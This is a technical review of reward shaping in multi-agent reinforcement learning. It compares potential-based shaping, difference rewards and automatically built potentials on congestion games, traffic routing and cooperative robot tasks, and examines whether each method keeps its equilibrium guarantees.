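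Success with such a potential is weak evidence that shaping can solve a congestion problem, because a designer who knows the right section for every agent could send the agents there directly. The experiment does show that 100 independent learners can take up individual advice. If the base reward is G or D, that reward also supports the recommended arrangement after the bonuses end. But the speed of learning with Overcrowd One is close to a best case, so it is a poor guide to what a designer with only a rough idea of the solution could expect.

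The Middle potential is the same for every agent and would be disastrous if they all followed it permanently. Yet Devlin and colleagues found that it was the best of the four potentials for agents learning from G, better even than Overcrowd One.

A likely reason is that Middle brings the agents into a situation where G is easy to learn from. If all agents are on section 3, the first to move to an empty section raises G by 0.87, and the second to join it there adds 0.64. These gains are much larger than the differences of about 0.1 that agents face when everyone chooses at random, and there is little noise while most agents stay in the crowd. The gain from each further arrival falls to 0.03 for the seventh and becomes negative for the eighth. Middle only has to gather the crowd on the right section, and some of the agents can then learn from G to leave it.

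Spread steers agents toward the even split, which selfish agents reach without any advice. Mannion later adapted all four potentials for another congestion problem and judged that Spread contained very little useful knowledge and that Overcrowd All was misleading.

Overcrowd All lowered the final performance of agents learning from G and of those learning from D. Seven agents in a section get no bonus. If an eighth arrives, all eight get a score of 10, even though the section's value falls by 0.024. If a fourteenth arrives, everyone there loses the bonus. One agent's choice can therefore give the others a large bonus or take it away. At most 65 agents can have the bonus at once, 13 in each of five sections, so at least 35 always go without it.

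This potential doesn't change the equilibria, provided that each agent loses the score its section had when it arrived. Even so, the agents were still doing worse after 20,000 episodes. When training time is fixed, a bad potential can therefore make the result worse as well as delay it.

D made the agents less sensitive to a poor choice of potential. Agents with D and Overcrowd All, the worst potential for D, reached about the same final performance as agents with G and Middle, the best potential for G.

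### Results on the beach

In the one-step version, agents with L did worst. Agents with G did significantly better, and agents with D did significantly better than those with G. DRiP with Overcrowd One learned fastest and reached the highest global reward. CaP improved on G, but G with Overcrowd One did better than CaP.

Mannion's rerun gives figures for four of the schemes. It used the same settings, with 50 runs of 10,000 episodes, and averaged G over the last 1,000 episodes of each run.

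| Scheme | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| L | 5.75 | 5.76 |
| G | 7.29 | 6.98 |
| CaP | 7.98 | 7.54 |
| D | 10.19 | 10.16 |
| Best possible | 10.30 | 10.30 |

Agents with L finished almost exactly at 5.74, the value of the even split. In the one-step version, the group would have done better if they had kept choosing at random. CaP closed 23 per cent of the gap between G's result and the best possible result in the one-step version, and 17 per cent in the five-step version. D closed 96 per cent in both.

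Since D comes so close to the optimum, a potential can hardly improve its final result on this beach, but DRiP can shorten the time agents take to get there. Devlin and colleagues counted agents as having converged at the first ten consecutive episodes within 5 per cent of the average for the final 150. By this measure, DRiP with Overcrowd One converged 23.8 times faster than D in the one-step version, although that potential already contains the answer.

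In the five-step version, DRiP was again significantly better than every other scheme, but CaP overtook G with Overcrowd One. Devlin and colleagues stress how much a small change in the problem weakened the hand-written potential. In Mannion's rerun, CaP's own result fell from 7.98 to 7.54 with the longer episodes, so it seems to have moved ahead because Overcrowd One lost even more of its effect.

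The size of the potential is probably part of the reason. In the one-step version, a bonus of 9 is larger than the global reward G of 6 or 7 that an agent receives early in learning. Over five steps, the agent collects G five times, for a total of at least 30, but the bonus is only 10. The designer would have had to scale up the potential to give the bonus the same relative weight. Coordination is also harder because agents can now reach any section, and the crowd no longer has to form on section 3.

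Starting positions also seem to affect how well D works. On Malialis and colleagues' six-section beach, agents start evenly spread, and those with D reached the highest global reward only when episodes had at least 15 steps. With five steps, they levelled off well below it. D gives agents the weakest incentive to move when they are evenly spread, whereas two hotels produce an uneven spread from the first move.

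Devlin and colleagues ran the same comparisons on the El Farol bar problem and report very similar results.

### Four agents on a grid

The second set of experiments tested the schemes on a problem without congestion, with few agents but many more states. Four agents start near the centre of a square grid and try to observe four points of interest near its corners. One point, chosen at random for each run, has a value of 5 and the others each have a value of 1. An agent within two squares of a point observes it at full value. Between two and ten squares away, the observation is worth the point's value divided by the square of the distance, and beyond ten squares it is worth nothing.

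The global reward counts only the best observation of each point, so the agents should spread out. The local reward counts everything an agent observes, even if another agent has a better view. D is the amount by which an agent improves on the best observations of the others. For example, if two agents are three and five squares from the valuable point, their observations are worth 0.56 and 0.20. D is 0.36 for the nearer agent and zero for the other. If both come within two squares of the point, D is zero for both, because removing either would not change the global reward.

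The hand-written potential was the agent's distance from the centre. Devlin and colleagues point out that this formula contains no information about where the points are or what they are worth. It is still a better guide than it may appear, because agents that start in the centre need to go outwards to find something near the corners, although it doesn't indicate which corner to choose.

On a 10 by 10 grid with 50 steps per episode, DRiP did best and CaP again significantly improved on G. The local reward did as well as D. Agents rarely get in one another's way here, so a selfish agent is less likely to harm the group than on a crowded beach.

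The larger grid had 100 by 100 squares and 250 steps per episode, and each action failed 5 per cent of the time. The agents distinguished only blocks of squares. L now did significantly better than D. Adding the potential to D raised performance by 196 per cent, and DRiP was again the best scheme. The potential also improved L, but by much less.

The gain of 196 per cent is so large partly because D did badly without shaping. An agent can observe a point only from within ten squares, and in the middle of the large grid it is much farther away than that, so most of its early rewards are zero whichever base reward it receives. When it does find a point, D still gives it nothing if another agent has an equally good view. The potential gives the agent a direction to move in across the large area where the base reward gives none.

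The shaping favours moving outward even though most outward steps earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent 50 squares from the centre receives 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for moving one square out and 0.9 × 49 − 50 = −5.9 for moving one square in. Moving out is better by 1.8 on that step.

This is stronger evidence for hand-written potentials than the success of Overcrowd One, because a designer could plausibly know that agents should leave the centre without knowing the solution. CaP's gain on the small grid is harder to explain because, as on the beach, the other agents sense only their own positions, so no agent can affect its own counterfactual. One possibility is that the counterfactual tends to rise during an episode as the others spread out, while the agent is also moving away from the centre. The agent's table does not record the time, so the agent may attribute the rise to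 its new position.

### The choice between CaP and DRiP

Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP if an application needs the theoretical guarantee of potential-based shaping, and DRiP if it does not. Each method adds a potential to a reward and keeps that reward's equilibria, but CaP uses G and DRiP uses D, whose equilibria can differ from those of G. DRiP performed better in every experiment, so the choice seems to be between this guarantee and better performance.

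However, D keeps the equilibria of G in one-shot games, as Garrido-Merchán also proves for pure equilibria, and in longer games where the agents cannot react to one another. The agents in the beach and grid experiments cannot react to one another because they sense only their own positions, so DRiP keeps the equilibria of G there too.

The choice starts to matter when agents can see and respond to one another, as drivers do when they leave a lane that is filling up. If the designer must then preserve the equilibria of G, CaP will do so, as will any other potential added to G. CaP's advantage over the others is that no one has to write it. A designer with even a rough idea of the solution may do better with a simple potential such as Middle, which beat the potential encoding the full solution when the agents were learning from G.

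## Tests on a shared pasture, traffic lanes and a road network

On the beach, agents learning from the global reward, G, did better with a potential that drew them all to the middle than with one that contained the full solution. In *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) tested the same potentials on a different layout. They also compared scoring the places agents reach with scoring the moves that take them there. Other researchers changed the reward itself instead of using potentials, first for beaches and traffic lanes and then for roads that share segments.

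### A hundred herds on nine pastures

In the shepherd problem, 100 shepherds graze their herds on nine pastures in a three-by-three grid. Each pasture has a capacity of 4 herds, and its value follows the same formula as a beach section. The shepherds start in groups of 25 on the four pastures next to the middle one. Each chooses once whether to stay or move up, down, left or right. The best arrangement puts 68 herds on one pasture and 4 on each of the others, for a G of 11.77. An even spread gives 6.22, and random moves give 6.95 on average.

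Mannion and colleagues used the learning settings of the one-step beach experiments and adapted the four hand-written potentials. Overcrowd One sends each herd to its own place in the best arrangement. Middle recommends the middle pasture to everyone, Spread assigns the herds evenly, and Overcrowd All favours any pasture with 5 to 7 herds. In the state version, the score of 10 belongs to the pasture. In the action version, it belongs to any move that leads there, and the agent adds it to its estimate when choosing. These are the average values of G over the last 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, in 50 runs:

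| Potential | L, state version | L, action version | G, state version | G, action version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowd One | 6.23 | 11.74 | 10.25 | 11.73 |
| Middle | 6.26 | 0.45 | 10.50 | 0.47 |
| Spread | 6.23 | 6.32 | 8.31 | 6.43 |
| Overcrowd All | 4.91 | 6.72 | 6.22 | 5.06 |

Without a potential, agents reached 6.26 with the local reward (L), 7.23 with G and 9.68 with the difference reward (D). CaP, which uses the counterfactual as a potential, raised the result with G to 7.71.

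The state versions mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Selfish agents ended near the even spread with each of the three fixed potentials, because shaping cannot make a better arrangement stable under L. Under G, where the best arrangement is stable, Middle again beat Overcrowd One, and both beat D. Mannion and colleagues suggest that Overcrowd One helps only if nearly all the agents reach their assigned places at the same time.

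D did much worse here than on the beach. Its result lies between the values for six pastures at capacity (8.83) and seven at capacity (10.30), so the agents probably crowded two or three pastures instead of one. They have little incentive to correct this, because if a second pasture holds 25 herds, G rises by only 0.01 when one herd leaves.

### Scores on places and scores on moves

Mannion and colleagues conclude that action potentials are the best way to use precise knowledge, but that they do more damage when the knowledge is incomplete. A state potential affects an agent only after it has tried the recommended pasture, whereas an action potential affects its first choice. The clearest case is Middle, where the action version left almost every herd on the middle pasture. G was 0.47, and a single herd alone on another pasture would have added 0.78.

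However, the figures suggest that the action potentials were not working as potential-based shaping should. With Overcrowd One, Middle and Spread, agents behaved roughly as if they were simply obeying the advice, and it hardly mattered whether their base reward was L or G. Under L, a shepherd in the crowd of 68 receives almost nothing and would receive 1.43 by joining a pasture with 4 herds. Early in training, it randomly tries any particular alternative about once in 100 episodes, and roughly six tries would make that alternative look better. If the potential had cancelled out, the crowd should have broken up long before episode 10,000.

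The printed formulas contain a possible cause. Suppose an agent with the action version of Middle moves to the middle and stays there for the final step, when it loses 10. The estimate for the first move should include this loss, but the standard Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the new state, which will belong to an action with no potential and therefore no loss. If the program combined this update with the rule of adding the potential when choosing an action, the recommended move would keep an advantage of about 9 forever. Updating from the action the agent would choose next would remove this advantage.

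A second experiment by Mannion and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Twenty agents share one pasture, and each grazes between 0 and 6 animals. Each animal gains $1,000 in value if there are no more than 80 in total, and the gain falls steadily to $400 at 120 animals. If all the agents graze 4 animals, each earns $4,000. An agent that switches alone to 6 earns $5,820, and grazing 6 is the better choice whatever the others do. But if they all graze 6, each earns only $2,400, so this is a true tragedy of the commons, unlike the beach problem.

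In the one-step version, unshaped selfish agents earned a total of $51,617 out of a possible $80,000. A state potential that recommended 4 animals raised this only to $52,456, but the action version raised it to $79,559. A shaping reward that cancels out could not keep selfish agents at 4 animals once they had learned the true returns. Two state potentials that changed during learning also kept selfish agents well above the unshaped result, at $71,393 and $77,691. The scores from these potentials could be several times the $1,820 gain from overgrazing, so these agents may not have averaged out the noise.

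The action results are therefore good evidence that 100 agents can follow individual instructions, but they are little help in choosing which kind of potential to use. In these experiments, a designer with only a rough idea of the solution was safer scoring the places that agents reach and using G as the base reward.

### Grouping the resources

Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko proposed a different remedy in 2016, called resource abstraction. The designer divides the resources into groups and treats each group as one large resource. Its capacity Ψ and load X are the totals for its members, and its weight W is their average. An agent on resource s in group b then receives

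- L(s) if the resource is within its capacity
- −f(W_b, Ψ_b, X_b) if it is over capacity

where f is the function that gives the local reward. A small excess on one resource therefore brings a penalty based on the load of the whole group.

Resource abstraction is not potential-based shaping, because the difference between the new reward and L depends on where the agent ends up and is not subtracted when the agent leaves. It may therefore create or remove equilibria, and no theorem guarantees that the new ones will be good. In the beach problem, however, the designer wants to remove the selfish equilibrium.

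### Why agents crowd a group of one

On the beach with 100 agents and six sections of capacity 6, an agent on an overcrowded section receives the following penalties:

| Sections in the group | 17 agents on every section | One section has 7, any others have 6 | One section has 70, any others have 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −2.18 | −0.0006 |
| 2 | −2.00 | −4.40 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −6.61 | −0.86 |

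When all the sections are equally crowded, the penalty is proportional to the size of the group. An agent in a group of three can reduce its penalty from 3.00 to 0.90 by moving to a section that forms a group of its own. As more agents move there, the penalty shrinks towards zero, which makes the section more attractive still, and the other sections empty out. Once one of those sections is down to 6 agents, each agent in it receives 2.21, and a seventh agent joining it would receive −4.40 or −6.61. Agents in the crowd therefore stay where they are, and the best arrangement is stable.

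If the smallest group has two sections, the second is likely to become overcrowded as well. With 70 agents on one section and 6 on the other, an agent that moves to the second still receives −0.13, because the group's total load has not changed, but the six agents already there each lose more than 2. If the 76 agents end up split equally between the two sections, G is about 9.0, compared with the optimum of 11.04. With two groups of three sections, the corresponding value is about 7.5.

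Rădulescu and colleagues found this pattern when they recorded where the agents settled. With the sections grouped 5 + 1 or 2 + 1 + 3, agents crowded the section that was alone in its group. With a 4 + 2 grouping, they crowded both sections in the smaller group. To choose a good grouping, a designer must therefore already know that the best solution is to sacrifice one section, much as the designer of the Middle potential did.

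### A thousand agents, accidents and drivers who do not comply

Malialis and colleagues first tested seven groupings on this beach, with episodes of five steps. All seven gave a higher G than using L, G or D as the reward. The 2 + 1 + 3 grouping reached the optimum, and three others came close. With longer episodes, 2 + 1 + 3 reached the optimum again, but with one-step episodes it did not. No reward could have reached it in one step, because the optimum requires 70 agents in one section and at most 50 start within one move of any section.

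The larger test had 1,000 agents and 20 sections of capacity 18. With five steps, all but one of the groupings beat D, but none reached the optimum of 125.82. Reaching it was again impossible, because the optimum requires 658 agents in one section and at most 550 start within five moves of any section. With 10 or 20 steps, a grouping of 8 + 1 + 11 came close to the optimum and did significantly better than D.

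In the nine-lane traffic problem with 500 cars, resource abstraction again reached the highest G in five steps. The reward D did much better than the rewards L and G but did not match resource abstraction. Grouping lanes of equal weight, in groups of two or more, worked here because the lanes have room for all the cars, so none has to be overcrowded to relieve the others.

D may have been slower because it gave cars in the smallest lane almost no penalty at the start. The cars begin evenly spread, so this lane, with a capacity of 9, holds about 56. D for a car there is about −0.001, because one car's departure barely improves such a crowded lane. Under the grouping by weight, the same car receives about −1.84.

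Malialis and colleagues then simulated accidents in two lanes after 2,000 episodes. Each accident halved the lane's capacity and swapped its weight with that of a neighbouring lane. The total capacity fell from 609 to 509, still enough for 500 cars. Agents with resource abstraction lost performance but recovered fully with the same groups as before. Performance with D fell only slightly, performance with L never returned to its earlier level, and performance with G stayed poor throughout. The experiment did not test whether agents can detect an accident, because the program reset their exploration rate when the accidents happened.

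In another test, 25 per cent of the drivers ignored the scheme and stayed in their starting lanes. Resource abstraction and D lost little performance, and resource abstraction remained ahead. But the test was mild, because about 14 drivers were stuck in each lane and only the smallest lane had too little room for them. This lowers the highest possible G from 17.66 to about 16.9.

Malialis and colleagues also simulated a gradual introduction of the scheme, with 25, 50, 75 and then 100 per cent of drivers taking part. Resource abstraction did best. At 25 per cent participation, however, the drivers who stay in their lanes overload five of the nine lanes, which limits G to about 11.8 under any reward. With 1,000 cars, some congestion is unavoidable. Resource abstraction again did best, and its performance recovered after the accidents.

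### The disputed comparison with D

Rădulescu and colleagues repeated the 100-agent beach experiment with the same learning settings, running 50 trials of 4,000 episodes. With the misprint in D's formula corrected, D matched the best groupings, all of which contained a group with only one section. Groupings whose smallest group had two sections came next, followed by the 3 + 3 grouping, which still beat G and L.

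The new results remove the main evidence that resource abstraction is better than D on the beach. They also cast doubt on the comparison with 1,000 agents, which used the same beach formula. The traffic lane results are less affected, because Malialis and colleagues derived D for the lanes from a general formula that they printed correctly. Rădulescu and colleagues did not repeat the lane tests. The weak signal in overcrowded lanes is a separate reason for agents to learn slowly with D there.

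### Three paths that share roads

Rădulescu and colleagues also built a small road network in which the resources are not independent. Fifty agents travel from A to D by one of three paths: through B (ABD), through C (ACD), or through B and then C (ABCD). The third path shares road AB with the first and road CD with the second. An agent's local reward is the sum of the values of the roads it uses, and G counts each road once.

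In the first version, every road has a capacity of 5 and the same value formula as a beach section. One of the two best arrangements, with a G of 5.22, puts 4 agents on ABD, 4 on ABCD and the other 42 on ACD:

| Road | Load | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 8 | 1.615 |
| BD | 4 | 1.797 |
| BC | 4 | 1.797 |
| AC | 42 | 0.009 |
| CD | 46 | 0.005 |

No road is exactly at capacity, so the designer cannot describe the solution as crowding some roads and filling the rest to capacity. A fifth agent on ABD would raise the value of BD by 0.04 but lower the value of AB by 0.13.

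D reached the optimum, but no grouping did, whether Rădulescu and colleagues grouped whole paths or individual roads. The best grouping combined BC and BD and kept every other road separate. Even with this grouping, the optimum is not stable. An agent on ACD receives −0.01, but if it switched to ABD it would receive 1.84 for BD and −1.49 for AB, or 0.35 in total. It would therefore gain by switching, although G would fall by 0.08. Under D, it would receive −0.003 for staying and −0.085 for switching, so it stays.

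Grouping paths ABD and ACD together and leaving ABCD on its own gave a lower G than using L or G as the reward. As on the beach, the agents crowded onto the option left on its own, but ABCD uses three of the five roads, so the crowding also congested the other two paths.

In the second version, the roads used the traffic lane formula, and AC and BD had higher weights than the others. The best solution was now to sacrifice ABCD, and both D and the grouping that had been worst reached this optimum. A designer who applied resource abstraction to a new network without knowing its best solution could therefore do worse than with no grouping.

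### From small simulations to city traffic

A test on five roads is enough to show that a method can fail, but it can't show that the method will work in a city, and Rădulescu and colleagues themselves call for tests on larger networks. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) reports that the performance of reinforcement learning in route choice varies greatly with the road layout and the distribution of demand. Good results on one network may therefore not carry over to another.

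*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides 29 real road networks with realistic demand so that researchers can compare learning methods. In the first tests on three of these networks, four standard multi-agent algorithms rarely did better than simulated human drivers, despite long training. Such algorithms often need millions of episodes, and a single run of a detailed simulator can take hours for a large city.

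One way around this is to simplify the problem. *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses one agent for each origin-destination pair instead of one for each driver, which cuts the number of agents by a factor of about a hundred. Its method came close to optimal solutions on three small and medium-sized networks, but it calculated travel times from formulas that do not capture all the complexity of real traffic.

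The most direct test of a reward like D at this scale comes from Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. Their reward for a self-driving car is

−(own travel time) − β × (total delay to everyone else)

The program measures the delay in the same way as in the earlier two-route experiment. With β = 1, the reward is exactly D when G is minus the total travel time. In Ingolstadt, 40 per cent of the 1,035 vehicles were self-driving. The self-driving vehicles trained for 10,000 simulated days, equivalent to 27 years of daily commuting.

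With selfish rewards, human drivers' journeys became 1.66 per cent longer than before the self-driving cars arrived, and the self-driving cars' journeys became 3.74 per cent shorter. With β = 0.1, human drivers' journeys became 1.06 per cent longer and the self-driving cars' journeys 3.79 per cent shorter. The average saving across all vehicles rose from 0.50 to 0.88 per cent, but this increase is about as large as the standard deviation across the three repetitions.

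Raising β to 0.2 eliminated the improvement in the overall saving. In the French town of Provins, β = 1 also gave worse overall travel times than smaller weights. This is surprising because D is meant to reduce total travel time. Noise may explain it, since the delay term adds up small changes in the journeys of hundreds of other vehicles. Another possible explanation is that later cars can react to earlier ones, because each car receives travel times estimated from those that have already left. In that case, D and G may have different equilibria.

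Computing the delays took about 4.1 million additional simulations in Ingolstadt. Psarou and colleagues reduced this to about 2.5 million by giving the social reward only to the most influential 40 per cent of cars. The lower figure includes the runs needed to identify those cars. With this change, human drivers' journeys were 1.25 per cent longer than before.

These city tests changed the base reward and did not use potential-based shaping. In 2017, Mannion and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had applied potential-based shaping to congestion games, the beach experiments by Devlin and colleagues. Mannion's doctoral thesis, from the same year, applied it to a related problem, traffic signal control. It used an action potential to encourage the agent controlling a signal to give the longest queue a green light. In simulations of three separate junctions, this cut average waiting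 times by 10.5, 1.6 and 5.3 per cent. Each junction had only one learning agent, so these tests do not show whether a potential can help several signals to coordinate.

*PeersimGym* (2024), a simulator for deciding where networked devices should send their computing tasks, includes a shaping reward equal to the new state's potential minus the old state's. The formula leaves out the discount factor, so the equilibrium guarantee applies to it only if agents do not discount future rewards.

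In *Hybrid Differential Reward* (2025), a potential that peaks at a vehicle's target point gives higher rewards for lane changes towards the target than for changes away from it. Such a potential indicates which lane a driver needs. To deal with congestion, it would also have to reflect how many other drivers need the same lane.

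## Building the potential automatically

Most of the potentials that helped in the beach and pasture problems came from people who already knew something about the solution. In a city's road network, perhaps nobody knows which drivers should take which route, so a designer would want a program to produce the potential.

The ideal potential is each state's value to the agent at the equilibrium the designer wants. The agents are still learning these values, so an automatic method has to estimate them roughly from something easier to obtain. The guarantee about equilibria holds however inaccurate the estimate is, but only if the program subtracts the same potential it added and leaves the agent with none when the episode ends.

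### Turning a plan into a potential

A planner that solves a simplified version of the task before learning starts can supply the potential with less effort. In STRIPS, a standard planning language, the designer describes each operation by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, and the planner searches for a sequence of operations that reaches the goal. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, turned such plans into potentials for a grid game in which two agents collect six flags spread over seven rooms. Typical operations are "move from hall A to room A" and "take flag A". The plan leaves out the individual steps across the floor, which the agents have to learn.

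The program converts each plan into a numbered list of states. An agent's potential is its position in the list multiplied by a constant. In one version, agent 1's plan has nine steps and the highest potential is 600, the largest possible reward, so each step adds 66.7. Taking flag A moves the agent from step 1 to step 2 and, with γ = 0.99, earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 133.3 − 66.7 = 65.3. Wandering around room A without taking the flag loses 0.67 per move. An agent that leaves the plan keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited, so exploring reduces its reward only slightly.

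This last rule makes the potential depend on the agent's history, but the scores still cancel, because the program sets each score when the agent enters a state. Final states have a potential of zero and the discount factors match, so the method meets the conditions of the proof for potentials that change over time.

Each agent received a reward of 100 for every flag that the pair collected, but only after both had reached the goal. In one condition, a central planner divided the flags between them. Agents with these joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags, and did significantly better than agents with individual plans or no shaping.

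### When the agents' plans conflict

In the individual condition, each agent planned as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. If both agents follow these plans, one soon cannot continue because the other has already taken its next flag.

These agents still did better than unshaped ones. Typically, agent 2 collected all six flags while agent 1 went straight to the goal. The pair earned the full 600, but later than agents that shared the work, so discounting reduced its value more. This behaviour may well be a poor equilibrium of the original game, since agent 1 has little to gain by helping if agent 2 will collect everything anyway.

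Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies. With competitive rewards, agent 1 took part again, but both agents left for the goal after two or three flags because they could not rely on finding the next one. Starting all estimates at 600 instead of zero made the agents explore more, and they often learned to divide the flags. However, the improvement for agents with individual plans was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). On a map with twelve flags, learning from these high estimates took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

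Plans with less overlap also helped, but agents need some coordination to produce them. Adding a third agent made conflicts on the larger map easier to resolve, because the new agent started in the middle and most flags were then clearly closest to one agent.

Congestion problems are rarely so easy to divide among agents. In the traffic lane problem, if all 500 drivers planned as if alone, each would choose a lane of weight 10. In the beach problem, every section is worth the same to a lone tourist, so an individual plan gives no reason to prefer one. A central planner could avoid these conflicts, but it would have to solve the congestion problem first, and its plan would amount to the Overcrowd One potential. The flag experiments were purely cooperative, so they do not show how well plans work when crowding makes resources less valuable.

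### Estimating the counterfactual

CaP, which uses the global reward without the agent as its potential, needs no plan, but it needs a way to calculate that reward. Mannion replaced the calculation with an estimate and found that agents in the beach problem did about as well as with the exact version. The estimated version is the only method in this section that researchers tested on a standard congestion problem. Matching the exact version is a modest success, because that version had closed less than a quarter of the gap between the result with G and the best possible result.

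A rough estimate is safer in a potential than in the difference reward, D, where a small error can outweigh an agent's incentive to stay in the best arrangement. In a potential, the error cancels as long as the program subtracts the same estimate it added.

### Scores from vision-language models

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes its potential from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A program draws the current state of a simulated football match as a diagram. CLIP then measures how closely the diagram matches a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack", and this similarity is the potential. Eleven agents play against a scripted team and receive a base reward only when they score. Training lasts 300 epochs, and every 50 epochs a second model processes a replay and the training records,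 then selects another sentence.

The method won more matches than three standard algorithms, with a larger advantage against the harder opponent. It also beat a potential based on expected threat, a measure of how likely possession at each point on the pitch is to lead to a goal. Expected threat resembles a state value much more closely than a similarity score does. However, the researchers calculated it from the 2018 World Cup, so it describes possession by professional footballers, and the same position may be worth much less to agents that have not learned to pass.

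The proof that shaping leaves equilibria unchanged covers one fixed sentence and a final potential of zero. Changing the sentence between matches is also safe, because each match still uses a single potential. But the printed algorithm puts the change inside the loop over time steps and scores both states with the current sentence. If the sentence changed during a match, the program would add one score for a state and later subtract a different score for the same state.

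The researchers also wanted the agents to play in ways people recognise as sensible. A fixed sentence about attacking produced teams that took more shots, while one about dribbling produced teams that passed more. If the guarantee holds, the potential cannot make either style more rewarding in the long run, so the styles must differ because the teams reached different equilibria or had not finished learning.

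### Components chosen by language models

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) use language models more narrowly in *LLM-ALSO*. They tested their method on Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative game in which agents search a grid for food and may have to collect it together. They wrote six components for the potential, including progress towards food, map coverage and how evenly the agents divide their targets. One language model diagnoses problems from the training records, and another proposes weights for the components.

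The program tests each proposal by training a short branch from the current point, alongside a branch with unchanged weights. It adopts a proposal only if that branch clearly does better. In one run, the best proposal at the first checkpoint scored 0.383 against 0.216 for unchanged weights, so the program adopted it. At the second checkpoint, the best proposal scored only 0.002 higher, so the program kept the existing weights.

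These are average returns over training under the original reward, where 1 is the maximum. QMIX and MAPPO are two standard multi-agent learning algorithms.

| Algorithm and task | No shaping | Fixed weights | Weights chosen once by a language model | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 8 × 8 grid, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| QMIX, 10 × 10 grid, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
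| QMIX, 15 × 15 grid, 3 agents, 4 foods | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| MAPPO, 15 × 15 grid, 3 agents, 4 foods | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The comparison favours LLM-ALSO because it uses much more training. In most settings, the final run lasted 2.05 million steps, but the search for weights took six runs of 850,000 steps and 14 branches of 300,000, or 9.3 million steps. Some of these steps became part of the final run. Picking the best of several noisy branches can also improve the result even if the weights make no difference. A fairer test would give the unchanged weights the same number of branches and keep the best one.

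Wu and colleagues do not assume that their method preserves the equilibria, because the potential depends on a record of earlier events, such as failed attempts to collect food. This dependence alone would do no harm, since history-based potentials still cancel. A bigger concern is that they state no rule for setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so the final potential may remain in the agents' returns.

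### Ranking the agents' contributions

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds potentials from comparisons between agents. At each decision during training, a vision-language model receives the camera views of two robots and a description of their task. It picks the robot that is contributing more, or declares a tie. The model compares each pair twice, with the images in a different order, because such models can favour an image because of its position.

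The program then fits a score cᵢ to each robot using the Bradley–Terry model, in which robot i beats robot j with probability

exp(cᵢ) / [exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ)]

A robot's potential is exp(cᵢ) divided by the sum of this quantity over all active robots, so the potentials add up to 1. If three robots have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their potentials are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. With only two robots, each one's potential equals the share of comparisons it won, counting a tie as half a win.

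These potentials approximate state value poorly. The robots earn 1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or running out of time, so each state has the same value for all of them, and states closer to success have higher values. The robots' potentials, however, cannot all rise together. For example, if two robots contribute equally throughout, each robot's potential stays at 0.5 until the final state.

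The method nevertheless raised success rates a great deal. These are the results after 50 million steps, with and without shaping:

| Task | No shaping | MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots pass through a doorway | 2% | 52% |
| Three robots herd sheep into another room | 6% | 68% |
| Four robots collect balls | 3% | 46% |

One reason may be that the comparisons reward a robot for turning towards the task. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was usually right when at least one camera showed something useful, and made most of its mistakes when both robots faced a wall. Overall, its judgements matched a detailed measure of progress 70 per cent of the time. Asking the model to score each robot directly gave worse and less stable results on these tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained two robots in a simulated copy of a real room, using a smaller model for the comparisons. The real robots then passed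 through the doorway in 16 of 25 trials.

The final potential is zero, and the shaping formula uses the score each state had when the robot entered it, as the proof for changing potentials requires. But robots can run out of power during an episode and return later, and the definition has no rule for a robot that leaves early. A robot could gain by running out of power while it ranks highly, unless the program subtracts the robot's potential when it leaves.

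The doorway resembles a congestion problem because both robots need the same narrow passage, but they also share a reward. The method would take much more computation with large groups. Four robots need 12 comparisons per decision, while 100 agents would need 9,900, or 198 million over one 20,000-episode run of the one-step beach experiment.

### Rewards learned from whole episodes

Other methods work backwards from completed episodes. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) divide the team's final reward among the agents and time steps, and add each agent's portion to its original reward. They say this is equivalent to potential-based shaping without discounting. Their potential at each step is the team's final reward multiplied by the share the agent has accumulated so far.

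This number depends on how the episode will end, so it is not a score for the current state. It also finishes at the agent's full share of the team's reward instead of at zero. Suppose the team earns 10 and an agent's share is 50 per cent. Under the formula, the agent receives 10 + 5 = 15. If the team earns 9 but the agent's share rises to 90 per cent, the agent receives 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. The agent therefore receives more when the team does worse, and the claimed guarantee fails. The method still learned faster than several alternatives in a simulated battle.

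ARMS replaces the original reward, and Abboud and Gal do not claim that it is potential-based. They prove their result one agent at a time. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent's best responses stay the same if the new reward ranks every pair of possible trajectories in the same order as the original reward. If this holds for every agent and all policies of the others, the equilibria stay the same. This is consistent with the theorem that only potential-based additions are safe in every game, because the new reward only has to suit one particular game.

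The proof assumes that the rewards, the environment and the other agents' policies are all deterministic. The crate game shows why random policies matter. Suppose a new reward pays 9 instead of 5 when both robots choose the light crate, but still pays 10 when both choose the heavy crate and nothing for a mismatch. The ranking of outcomes and the two pure equilibria stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, however, each robot's probability of choosing the heavy crate rises from 1/3 to 9/19, or about 0.47. The better pure equilibrium also becomes harder to learn, because a robot now needs its partner to choose the heavy crate almost half the time before the heavy crate is its own better choice. A ranking preserves only which option is better, while potential-based shaping also preserves how much an agent gains by switching.

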